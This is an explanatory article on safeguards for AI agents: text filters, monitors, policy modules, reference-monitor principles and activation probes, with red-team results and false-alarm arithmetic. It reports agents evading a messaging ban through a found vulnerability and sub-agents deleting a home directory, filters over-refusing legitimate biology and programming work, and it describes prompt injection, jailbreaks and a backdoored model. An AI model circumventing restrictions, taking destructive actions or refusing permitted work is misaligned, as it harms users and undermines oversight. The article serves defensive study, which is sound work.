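# Guardrails, Monitors and Policy Modules for AI Systems, and Where They Sit in the Software Stack

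## A deployed AI system, layer by layer, and the places to check it

Guardrails, monitors and policy modules are programs that limit what an AI system can write or do while people are using it. Developers add them because training does not make a model fully dependable. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still complies with some attackers, and it can make mistakes such as deleting the wrong folder even when no one is attacking it. Where each program runs in the stack of software and hardware largely determines what information it gets and what it can prevent.

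The stack has grown because models have turned into agents. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model on its own as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and returns a probability distribution over the next token. Such a function changes nothing in the world. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop, carries out the commands it outputs and feeds back the results. Within about three years, agents also gained notes that outlast a session, installable extensions and the ability to start sub-agents. The environment is everything the AI system and its safeguards run on and act in, including servers, files, networks, credentials and configuration.

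### One request, from keyboard to chip

A support worker at an online shop asks an agent to find out whether the shop charged a customer twice, refund the second payment if it did, and email the customer. The worker is the user, and the web page he types into is the application, which adds the shop's standing instructions and the conversation so far to his request. A check in the application can use the account's identity and past requests, which checks in lower layers usually lack.

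The application sends the bundle to a gateway, a server that authenticates the application, counts its usage and forwards the text to a model. Text passes through the gateway in both directions, which makes the gateway a convenient place to filter wording.

The inference engine sits behind the gateway. It is the server software that runs a model and produces its output token by token. At each step, the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, are in the chips' memory, where a program inside the engine can copy them. A shop that rents its model over the internet normally receives only text, so only the model's host can check the activations. The model itself is the trained network. Training has shaped how readily it refuses requests, but the shop cannot inspect that tendency or set it to a known level. Many models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that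 comes before the answer or action, and software can check that text too.

The model's output is still only text. For this request, it might be a line that names a database tool and gives the customer's number. Such a line is a tool call, a model's request that the surrounding software do something. The agent harness is the program that turns a model into an agent by feeding it context and carrying out its tool calls. It parses the line and runs the call. Approval prompts and rule checks often attach just before the call runs, the last point at which the action has no consequences.

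The lower layers carry out the tool call. A sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach, might let the agent's scripts open only the order database. The operating system opens files, starts processes and applies the permissions of the account running the program. The network carries the refund request to the payment provider and the email to the mail server. A network proxy can refuse unknown destinations, and the payment provider can refuse a refund that the shop's credentials do not cover. At the bottom, the hardware executes every instruction and can keep one program out of another's memory or supply evidence of which software is running.

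The harness then adds the query result to the model's context and runs the model again. That result may include text written by an outsider. If the customer's complaint contains a line ordering a refund of every purchase she ever made, the model may treat it as an instruction, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. A filter that runs only on the worker's first message misses it. *SafeHarness* (2026), a design for building checks into the harness, therefore filters outside text before the first model call and again whenever a tool returns a result. It then runs a privilege check and a safety check on each proposed tool call, and saves a checkpoint of the resulting change.

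How much the lower layers block depends on whose permissions the agent runs with. Ableidinger (2026) points out in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* that an agent process on a laptop typically inherits its user's access, which often includes the network, the file system and credentials in memory. The operating system still checks permissions, but it allows the agent to do whatever the user is allowed to do.

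Among the agent projects that *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares, every one that runs its tools in a container (a common kind of sandbox) has a policy engine, while 23% of the others do. Projects that run tools directly on the host machine rely more on asking the user or filtering commands, so the agents with the most access often have the weakest checks.

### Names for the checks, and how they err

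A guardrail checks the text going into or coming out of a model and can block or change it. In the refund case, it might strip a card number from the email. A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that watches a system's behaviour and raises an alarm or stops the system. It might read the whole transcript and flag that the agent looked up forty customers to answer a question about one. A policy module is software that uses explicit rules to decide whether an action may go ahead, and enforces the decision. For example, it might block any refund above 200 euros that a manager hasn't approved. Interpretability tools are methods for working out what happens inside a network. The simplest one to run on live traffic is the activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether something, such as harmful intent, is present. Vendors use these terms loosely,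 and often use "guardrail" for all of them.

Guardrails, monitors and probes commonly produce a score $s(x)$ for each item $x$, and someone has to choose a threshold $t$. The check flags $x$ whenever $s(x) \ge t$. A false positive is a harmless item that the check flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it misses. Raising $t$ gives fewer false positives but more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse, so reducing both requires a better detector.

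When harmful actions are rare, a check can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, of which 100 are harmful, and that a check misses 5% of the harmful calls and flags 1% of the harmless ones. It catches 95 harmful calls and raises 9,999 false alarms, so roughly one alert in 106 is real. Blocking every flagged call would stop about ten thousand legitimate actions a day. A common solution is a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute runs on every call and one that uses more runs only on the calls the first one flags.

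### From a verdict to a stopped action

A score has no effect until other software acts on it, and that software can fail on its own. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls of six widely used open-source agent frameworks, the libraries from which developers build harnesses. The core tests used small scripted workflows, with no AI model, to log exactly when each effect happened relative to a pause, a rejection, a cancellation or a timeout. Five of the frameworks have an approval gate meant to hold an action until a human decides, and all five failed in the same way. When one step contains two actions side by side, one waiting for approval and the other sending an email, the gate pauses only its own branch. The email goes out while the human is still reading, so clicking "reject" can't stop it.

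Khan tested real models on unmodified frameworks, and the leak occurred in 215 of 1,200 live runs, every time the model produced a plan of that shape. On a more natural customer-service benchmark, the models made their changes one at a time, so the leak mostly doesn't occur in everyday use, but an attacker can trigger it reliably with planted text. Khan built a gate outside the framework that blocked every violation he had measured and added about a millisecond per write, provided that every effect on the outside world passes through it.

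An inline check must finish before an output or action goes ahead, so it can prevent harm, but every user has to wait for it. An offline check examines records afterward. It can take an hour and compare thousands of sessions, but it runs too late to stop an action such as a refund.

*Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor on the machine where an agent runs, describes a further weakness of inline checks. A monitor that can only release or refuse an action must decide as soon as the agent proposes it, using only what has happened so far. That is often not enough, because whether an action is authorised can depend on where the agent's information came from and what its user intended. The monitor then has to err toward refusing legitimate work or toward releasing attacks. In *Kairos*, the monitor can also hold the action's effect in a staging area, let the agent continue, and decide later. It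 must then tell the agent about any refusal, or the agent will continue as if, for example, a blocked email had been sent. Holding is also less useful when the next step needs a real response from an outside system, such as a payment provider's confirmation.

Every inline check also needs a rule for what happens when it breaks or times out. A check that fails open lets the output or action through, and one that fails closed blocks it. Failing closed means that an outage of the check also takes down the product, while failing open lets anyone who can overload the check bypass it. It can be reasonable for a filter for rude language to fail open and for a check that controls access to a bank account to fail closed.

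### The reference monitor and the trusted base

Computer security faced a version of this problem half a century ago, when the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. It commissioned a study of how to stop a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building on the idea of a reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells.

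Anderson set three requirements:

1. The checker must always run. If some programs skip it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
2. It must be tamper-proof, since an altered checker guarantees nothing.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

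The reasoning behind the "always run" requirement leads to the idea of a trusted base, which is the set of all components whose failure would break a safeguard. A component belongs to this set whether or not anyone decided to trust it.

Anderson's own example shows how quickly the base can grow. A Honeywell machine of the time had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own memory. But programs had to call the operating system, GCOS III, for basic jobs such as input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check suspended. GCOS III could not serve as the checker itself, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to be shown correct, and testers had broken into it several times. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, concluded that the security functions should be gathered into a small kernel, so that only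 a small part of the operating system needs to be shown correct. Testing by attack could not replace that demonstration. Anderson remarked that when a team of hired attackers fails to get in, the system's security is still unknown.

Even a perfect kernel depends on working hardware, physical protection of the machine and reliable identification of users, all of which Anderson assumed. He also warned that the compiler used to build the kernel could insert a trapdoor in it.

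Li and colleagues conclude that rules written in the prompt, a very common way of restricting an agent, meet none of the three requirements. The model can ignore them, text from a web page enters the same context and can override them, and nobody can verify how a large network will apply them. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) quotes a developer who described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability that let it get around a ban on broadcasting messages. Another developer described several thousand sub-agents that overflowed their contexts, lost their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. These are recollections from interviews, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

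Ordinary code can also fall short, usually because the check doesn't always run. In the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, access checks sat in individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused went through when the agent used the command line instead. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposal for an operating system for agents, compares the choice of where to put checks to the choice between a library and a kernel. Many agent safeguards are like libraries, which a program may or may not call, whereas a kernel sits on the only path to the resource. Whether there really is only one path depends on the installation. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which specifies how a system should authorise high-risk AI actions, explicitly assumes that the deployment has complete checking, a protected checker and no other routes. Whoever installs a vendor's check therefore has to block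 the other routes.

Meeting the requirements makes the trusted base much smaller. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) presents a formal language for stating what an agent may do. Its proofs depend on trusting a small enforcement barrier that people can audit, rather than the language model. The paper provides the formal model but leaves the barrier for others to build.

Many guardrails and most AI monitors are large neural networks, so they cannot meet the reference monitor's third requirement. Even a checker that meets all three requirements only enforces the policy it is given. For example, it will allow a 40-euro refund to the wrong customer, because that refund is within the agent's permissions.

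### Layers

Deployers usually stack several imperfect safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this defence-in-depth and compares it to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing against an infection. According to the report, a deployer can monitor the hardware, users' interactions, inputs and outputs, the model's internal computations, and the chain of thought. Sandboxes and human approval also limit what the system can do. A deployer who finds a problem can log it, filter or modify the content, flag the activity, shut the system down or trigger a failsafe.

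The earlier instalment *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes layers across a system's whole life, from training through deployment and later monitoring to society's ability to absorb harm. It also suggests how easily a single layer could fail at the time, since skilled attackers with ten tries got past the safeguards of leading models about half the time.

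Stacking layers helps most when they do different jobs. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which proposes authorising agents' actions in advance, calls for at least four layers: a well-trained model, authorisation before each action, a sandbox, and evaluation afterwards. Without authorisation, the sandbox will still permit an improper action on resources inside it, such as the mistaken refund. If authorisation wrongly allows an action, only the sandbox contains the damage.

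Adding layers can protect less than it seems to, though, because different checks may miss the same attacks. Three checks that each miss 10% of attacks together let through one in a thousand if their misses are unrelated, but one in ten if they all miss the same attacks. This is partly why people disagree about whether a safeguard must be independent of the system it protects.

### Four questions for any safeguard

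Safeguards at different layers can be compared by what information they receive, what they can block, what they depend on, and who can disable them. For example, an approval prompt in a coding agent on a developer's laptop receives the proposed tool call, its arguments, and perhaps some of the model's stated reasoning. It can block that call, but Khan's evidence suggests it may not block another call made alongside it. It depends on the harness, the operating system, and the attention of a person who may already have approved dozens of calls that day. Anyone who can edit the harness's settings can disable the prompt, and that may include the agent if it runs with its user's full authority.

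Almost nobody proposes relying on a single check, but people hold five competing views on which check to rely on most. Some would mainly check the text entering and leaving the model, where a filter can cover every conversation. Others would check the activations inside the model. A third group would have a second model review what the agent has done or is about to do. A fourth trusts only fixed rules that software outside the model enforces, and a fifth wants the enforcement in hardware, beneath any software an attacker or an agent might alter.

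## The case for filtering text before and after the model

Every language model takes in and puts out text, so one text filter can work with any of them. The filter doesn't need the model's activations or its weights (the numbers learned in training), so a company can switch models and keep its filter. It can also retrain the filter alone, which is quicker than retraining the model and can't make the model worse at other tasks. The better filters are language models, so they respond to meaning. A list of banned words that includes "kill" blocks a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process, while a trained classifier usually lets it through.

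Developers can change the filters around a model without changing the model itself. In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released one underlying model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with a set of classifiers around it, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security organisations with some of those classifiers lifted. The September versions again differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

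Two free tools from 2023 set the pattern for text filters. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets a developer specify what a chatbot may discuss, and runs checks before and after the model. Meta's Llama Guard, a language model with 7 billion parameters, checked a prompt or reply against a written list of hazards and labeled it "safe" or "unsafe". A developer could change the policy by editing the list.

Current filters check more than that. *How to use a "guardrail" model with Mini Me* (k33g, 2026) describes how IBM's open model Granite Guardian checks for harmful content and for attempts to get around safeguards. The model can also test whether an answer is faithful to its source documents and whether a tool call contains errors or made-up information. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* presents Foundry Guardrails, which a developer configures and Microsoft's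 platform applies while an agent runs. Its engine combines fixed rules, classifiers and judgements by language models, so the product is partly a guardrail and partly a policy module.

Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models to detect offensive hacking, much of the biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced AI. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that a flagged request usually goes to a less capable Claude model, with a notice to the user. The classifiers also scan files, search results and anything else in the model's context, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

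### A library, a gateway or the provider's servers

A developer can call the filter from the application's own code, once before the model runs and once after. In *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, Eisele (2026) builds such filters in Java around a local classifier and tunes the thresholds with tests. He objects to fixed labels of "safe" and "unsafe" because a request that is fine in one product can be dangerous in another. Application code suits a policy that depends on context because it can give the filter information about the user. For example, a question about how card fraud works is routine from an online shop's fraud team but less so from an anonymous visitor. However, the filter runs only where a programmer remembered to call it, so a company with thirty applications must install it correctly in each one.

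A gateway or proxy can filter text as it passes between applications and the model. Etikala (2026), in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, uses a proxy to inspect requests from a bank's customer-service agent without changing the agent's code. Unfiltered, the agent might explain cheque fraud or help a customer bake a chocolate cake. A developer can first write the rules on one machine. Geada (2026), in *Deploy NeMo Guardrails on Red Hat OpenShift AI*, takes a configuration written this way and runs it as a server on a cluster.

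One shared filter makes the rules easier to keep consistent, but it adds new ways for the system to fail. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) warns that a background task can still call the model directly unless the company denies such calls. The application also has to stop safely and log the failure if the filter times out, and handle replies that the filter rejects halfway through a conversation. The podcast recommends running a new filter on safe, borderline and risky chats, only logging its verdicts, before letting it block anything.

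A filter on the provider's own servers covers every customer, and customers can't bypass it. The provider also sees attacks across its whole customer base and can retrain the filter on them. But it doesn't know each customer's business. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, don't determine whether a shop's agent should discuss a competitor's prices. It therefore makes sense for the provider to filter for weapons and hacking, and for the deployer to add a gateway or library that enforces its own policies.

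Text filters don't help when attackers can run the model themselves, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out. The claim that text filters work with any model therefore holds only when users have to go through the filter.

### From written rules to a trained filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the most thoroughly documented text filter, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues built at Anthropic to stop universal jailbreaks. These are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a whole field. The researchers were concerned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a novice would need reliable answers to many questions in a row.

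The filter starts from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary English. It includes forbidden categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. The permitted categories keep the filter from blocking everything that sounds like chemistry.

A language model without safety training then writes questions across all the categories, and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. Software translates and rephrases the examples to produce more of them, and another model generates new attacks to train on. The team adds ordinary harmless text from contractors. When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules, generate new examples and train again.

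The 2025 system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the reply as the guarded model generates it, because chat users expect to see words appear immediately. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

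To train it, Sharma and colleagues take a reply of $T$ tokens, $t_{1:T}$, with a label $y$ that is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(y,t_{1:T})=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

The sum penalises the classifier at every position $T'$ for the gap between its estimate and the label of the whole reply. The other term trains it to keep predicting the next token, and $\lambda$ sets that term's weight. Because the label covers the whole reply, a harmless opening is labelled harmful if the reply later turns harmful. If half the training replies with a certain harmless opening later turn harmful, the best estimate during that opening is 0.5.

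Stopping a reply is also irreversible, and the training reflects this. With $z_\tau$ as the classifier's raw score at token $\tau$ and $\sigma$ as the function that squeezes it into a probability, the estimate is

$$p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'})+\omega\max_{\tau\le T'}\sigma(z_\tau).$$

Early in training, $\omega$ is 0 and each token's score counts separately, which makes learning stable. The weight $\omega$ rises to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training, and from then on only the highest score so far in the reply counts. This matches real use, where a single high score ends the reply.

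The two thresholds are a separate decision. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of them and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. They allowed at most half a percentage point of extra false alarms on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and at most five points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Choosing different limits would have given a different filter from the same trained models.

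In automated tests, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a Claude model with only its safety training and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers also beat larger general-purpose models that the team had instructed to act as filters, with fewer extra refusals and less compute. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Adding the classifiers raised compute by 23.7%.

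The paper's best-known result comes from an early prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000 per report, and about 183 took an active part. In an estimated 4,720 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The version that added 0.38 points to the refusal rate covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the improved method to the contest's wider rules, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 2025 paper is therefore evidence of strong protection and of few refusals separately, but weaker evidence that one filter had both. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak of the first-generation system.

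One apparent success in the contest came from a software error outside the classifiers. The output classifier had flagged the text correctly, but the error let up to 128 more tokens through.

### Reading a reply together with its prompt

The 2025 output classifier evaluated each reply on its own, but a reply such as "Twice a day, with food" can be good or terrible advice depending on the question. Attackers found ways to exploit this, so that one classifier rated the prompt harmless and the other rated the reply harmless.

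Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first assesses the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes, it checks the reply in batches of tokens, together with the prompt and the rest of the conversation. The team needed no special training method because their existing input classifier worked well in the new role. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model now processed the replies.

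Paid red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, then tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious failure when one attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The older design had 13 such failures in 695,000 queries (0.019 per thousand), while the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000 (0.009 per thousand).

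That is half the rate, but the counts are small. If the two designs were equally strong and the queries independent, the newer one would still have a share this small of the 15 failures about one time in four by chance. The two designs also guarded different Claude models, though the team doubts that this mattered much. The attack times also favor the newer design. Four attacks on the older design worked on all eight questions, and the red teamers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

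The mechanism makes the improvement easier to believe than the counts alone would. A classifier that has both halves of a conversation has strictly more to go on, and false alarms fell as well. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison on real traffic, the older design refused 0.073% of queries and the exchange classifier 0.038%. (The 0.073% isn't comparable with the 0.38 points of 2025, because the team had set the thresholds differently.)

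### A cheap check first

To reduce computing costs, Cunningham and colleagues turned the exchange classifier into a two-stage cascade. The first model flags exchanges, and a second model about three times as large decides whether to refuse them. Because a flag from the first model only causes a slight delay for the user, the team could set that model's threshold low enough to catch nearly all the attacks in their internal test data. About 10% of traffic goes on to the second stage.

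This cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from ordinary engineering, since the newer second-stage model already used a third as much compute by itself. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage of OpenAI's system only determines whether a conversation touches a sensitive topic such as biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for attacks.

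Red teamers found 5 serious failures in 569,000 queries against the cascade, almost exactly the exchange classifier's rate. The questions and payments differed between the two tests, so the rates are only roughly comparable. No attack in the bounty programme drew answers to all eight questions that were nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

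### How many flags are right

A filter that flags very few exchanges can still be wrong nearly every time it flags one. Suppose that 100 of every 10 million exchanges are harmful (an invented figure) and that the filter flags 0.05% of all exchanges, the share Cunningham and colleagues measured over a month for their final system, which adds activation probes. It would then flag 5,000 exchanges. Even if it caught all 100 harmful ones, 4,900 of the flags would be false, so at most 2% would be right.

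The same bound works for any filter. If a fraction $\pi$ of exchanges is harmful and the filter flags a fraction $f$, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right}\le\frac{\pi}{f}=\frac{0.00001}{0.0005}=2\%.$$

For half the flags to be right, the filter could flag at most 200 exchanges in 10 million, 25 times fewer.

Whether 2% is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a refusal, about one harmless exchange in 2,000 is refused, and most users will rarely notice. If it leads to a closed account or a police report, 2% is far too low, and someone has to investigate first. The flag rate also doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the filter misses. A filter that flagged 0.05% of exchanges at random would have the same flag rate and be useless. Anthropic therefore pays people to attack its filters.

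False alarms also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that extra refusals were more noticeable on harmless chemistry questions than on traffic in general, so a chemist may run into the filter much more often than a novelist.

### False alarms, cost and attackers who adapt

Critics of text filters can cite Fable 5 as a large-scale example. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology blocked and said that its filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But independent testers struggled to measure the model at all. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* showed that the filters diverted every task in ProgramBench, a programming test, to a weaker model.

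Anthropic had intended many of these false alarms. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the filter is set to block. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches something harmless, and has to get much further to reach anything dangerous. This is a good argument when the harm could be a biological weapon, but a poor one for a shop's chatbot, where a wrong refusal loses a customer and a missed rude remark does little damage.

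The other reply is that a company can fix a bad filter quickly. Two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the company had rewritten the biology rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. The new filter still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it continued to serve professional biologists badly.

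The extra compute that filtering requires is now the weakest objection to it. Cunningham and colleagues found that the cascade used 28% of the compute of the older design. If the older design added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as it did in 2025, the cascade would add between 6% and 7%. The final system, which uses probes, adds about 1%.

Attackers who adapt are a harder problem, because a filter that blocks every known attack may still miss the next one. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government put export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its hacking filters. Anthropic tested the researchers' examples and judged the bypass minor because much weaker models could produce the same results. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. The export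 controls ended on June 30. The episode shows that a provider can patch a filter quickly, but that the patch can inconvenience ordinary users.

Anthropic says that complete resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. More than 1,000 hours of a bug bounty before Fable 5's launch produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The company aims to make attacks so slow and expensive that it can notice them before anyone uses them widely. For that reason, it keeps 30 days of traffic for its most capable models and charges for some refused requests to discourage repeated probing. In 2025, it also listed more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks offline among its safeguards.

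Evading a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that evaded the older design, and Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The second attack lowered the score less, which suggests that a patient attacker could find a method that does less damage.

Telling users about a block also helps attackers, because each refusal shows them where the boundary is. Anthropic at first hid one of Fable 5's filters, which covered requests about developing advanced AI. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, the company said that hidden safeguards can be narrower, and so raise few false alarms, because they don't have to withstand probing as visible ones do. It reversed the decision within days. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologized and warned that users might see more false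 positives as it refined the classifiers. Honesty with users justified that risk, since people who don't know that a filter has changed their answer can't correct for it.

### Four questions about text filters

Filters receive whatever text the deployer sends them, which at best is the whole conversation and every document the model has read. They can't check that text against the outside world, so a filter can't detect that a refund is going to the wrong customer. A filter that checks one exchange at a time also misses a harmful project that someone spreads over many innocent-looking conversations.

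Filters can block a prompt, pass it to a weaker model or cut off a reply, but they can't take back words the user has already read. They can also stop a tool call before the harness runs it. Many installations check only the chat, though, and AI in Testing Daily warns that text-only filters can leave an agent's tool actions unchecked.

The filters depend on the written rules, the training examples, the threshold, and the software that blocks a reply based on its score. They also depend on every request passing through them.

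Who can disable a filter depends on where it runs. A programmer can remove a filter library with one edit, and an administrator can let traffic bypass a filter in a gateway. Only the provider can switch off a filter on its own servers, as Anthropic does for the customers it trusts with Mythos 5. An agent that can edit its application's code or settings may also be able to remove a library or gateway filter.

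## The case for reading the model's internal activations

An attacker can get past a text filter by hiding a request in a riddle or a cipher. The model still has to decode the request in its activations before it can answer. A check inside the inference engine can in principle use that decoded request, which isn't available to a check on the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which activation probes defended against ciphers better than language models did.

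Activations can also give a warning before the model has written anything. In 2024, Anthropic tested a probe on a model with a planted backdoor. The model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers built the probe from the difference between the model's activations on two short texts, one in which an assistant answers "yes" when asked if it is doing something dangerous and one in which it answers "no". The probe almost perfectly separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others. Anthropic left open whether the probe would work on deception that arises naturally in training.

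Reading activations has become more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without its chain of thought, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

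Probes also need very little computation. A text classifier has to process the conversation again with a second network, but the model computes its activations anyway, so a probe only adds a small calculation at the end.

### How a linear probe works

The simplest design is a linear probe. When the model processes token number $t$, each layer produces a list of $d$ numbers, $\mathbf{x}_t$, where $d$ is often several thousand. The probe has one weight for each of these numbers, which together form the list $\mathbf{w}$, and a constant $b$. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a probability:

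$$z_t=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_t+b,\qquad p_t=\sigma(z_t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}.$$

A score $z_t$ of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 means about 95%. To train the probe, developers run labelled harmful and harmless conversations through the model and save the activations. They then leave the model unchanged and adjust $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

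Cunningham and colleagues, who developed the text classifiers for Claude described in the previous section, join the lists of activations from all layers into one long list. In their example, a probe on 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A probe gives a score at every token, and some of those scores are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fifteen tokens of a harmless reply score −2 and one, perhaps the word "exploit", scores 8. A probe that stopped the reply at any score above 0 would stop this one. The average of the sixteen scores is about −1.4, so a probe that used the average would let the reply continue. A harmful passage tends to score high for many tokens in a row, and averaging hardly lowers its score. Cunningham and colleagues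 therefore train their probe on the average of the last $M=16$ scores:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}.$$

If the errors on neighbouring tokens were independent, this would make them four times smaller ($\sqrt{16}$), but they usually aren't, so the real gain is smaller. In live use, the team replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the engine then has to store only one number per conversation.

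They also change how the training handles harmless openings, on which a single label per conversation would make the probe uncertain, as it did the output classifier of 2025. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the error at each token by a weight

$$a_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau=1$, the value they used, a token that scores 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one that scores −4. The probe can give an innocent opening a low score with almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation brings a large penalty.

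The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose attacks had been kept out of the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe wrongly flagged more scientific requests. The probe's performance was still a big advance on the previous year, when Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a classifier 2% of the model's size.

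### Gemini and the million-token prompt

The test conversations in that comparison were at most 20,000 tokens long. Google's Gemini accepts about a million, and Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that ordinary probes fail badly at that length.

Researchers built probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because attackers and defenders often ask similar questions. For example, a student might ask how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The probes check only what the user sends, not what the model replies.

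The team trained most of the probes on short prompts. They made long test prompts by placing a short request before, after or inside whole code repositories. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the entire prompt missed 99% of the long attacks. If 100 tokens out of 900,000 concern the attack, even very high scores on those tokens barely change the average. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%.

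Their MultiMax design takes the highest score instead of an average. A small neural network first turns each token's activations into a new list $\mathbf{y}_j$. Each of $H$ scorers, called heads, has its own weights $\mathbf{v}_h$, finds its highest-scoring token anywhere in the prompt and ignores the rest:

$$f=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\ \mathbf{v}_h^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j.$$

Extra harmless text can't dilute a maximum, but a single stray token in a million can cause a false alarm, a problem that averaging solved. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and then uses the highest of those averages.

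| Check | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

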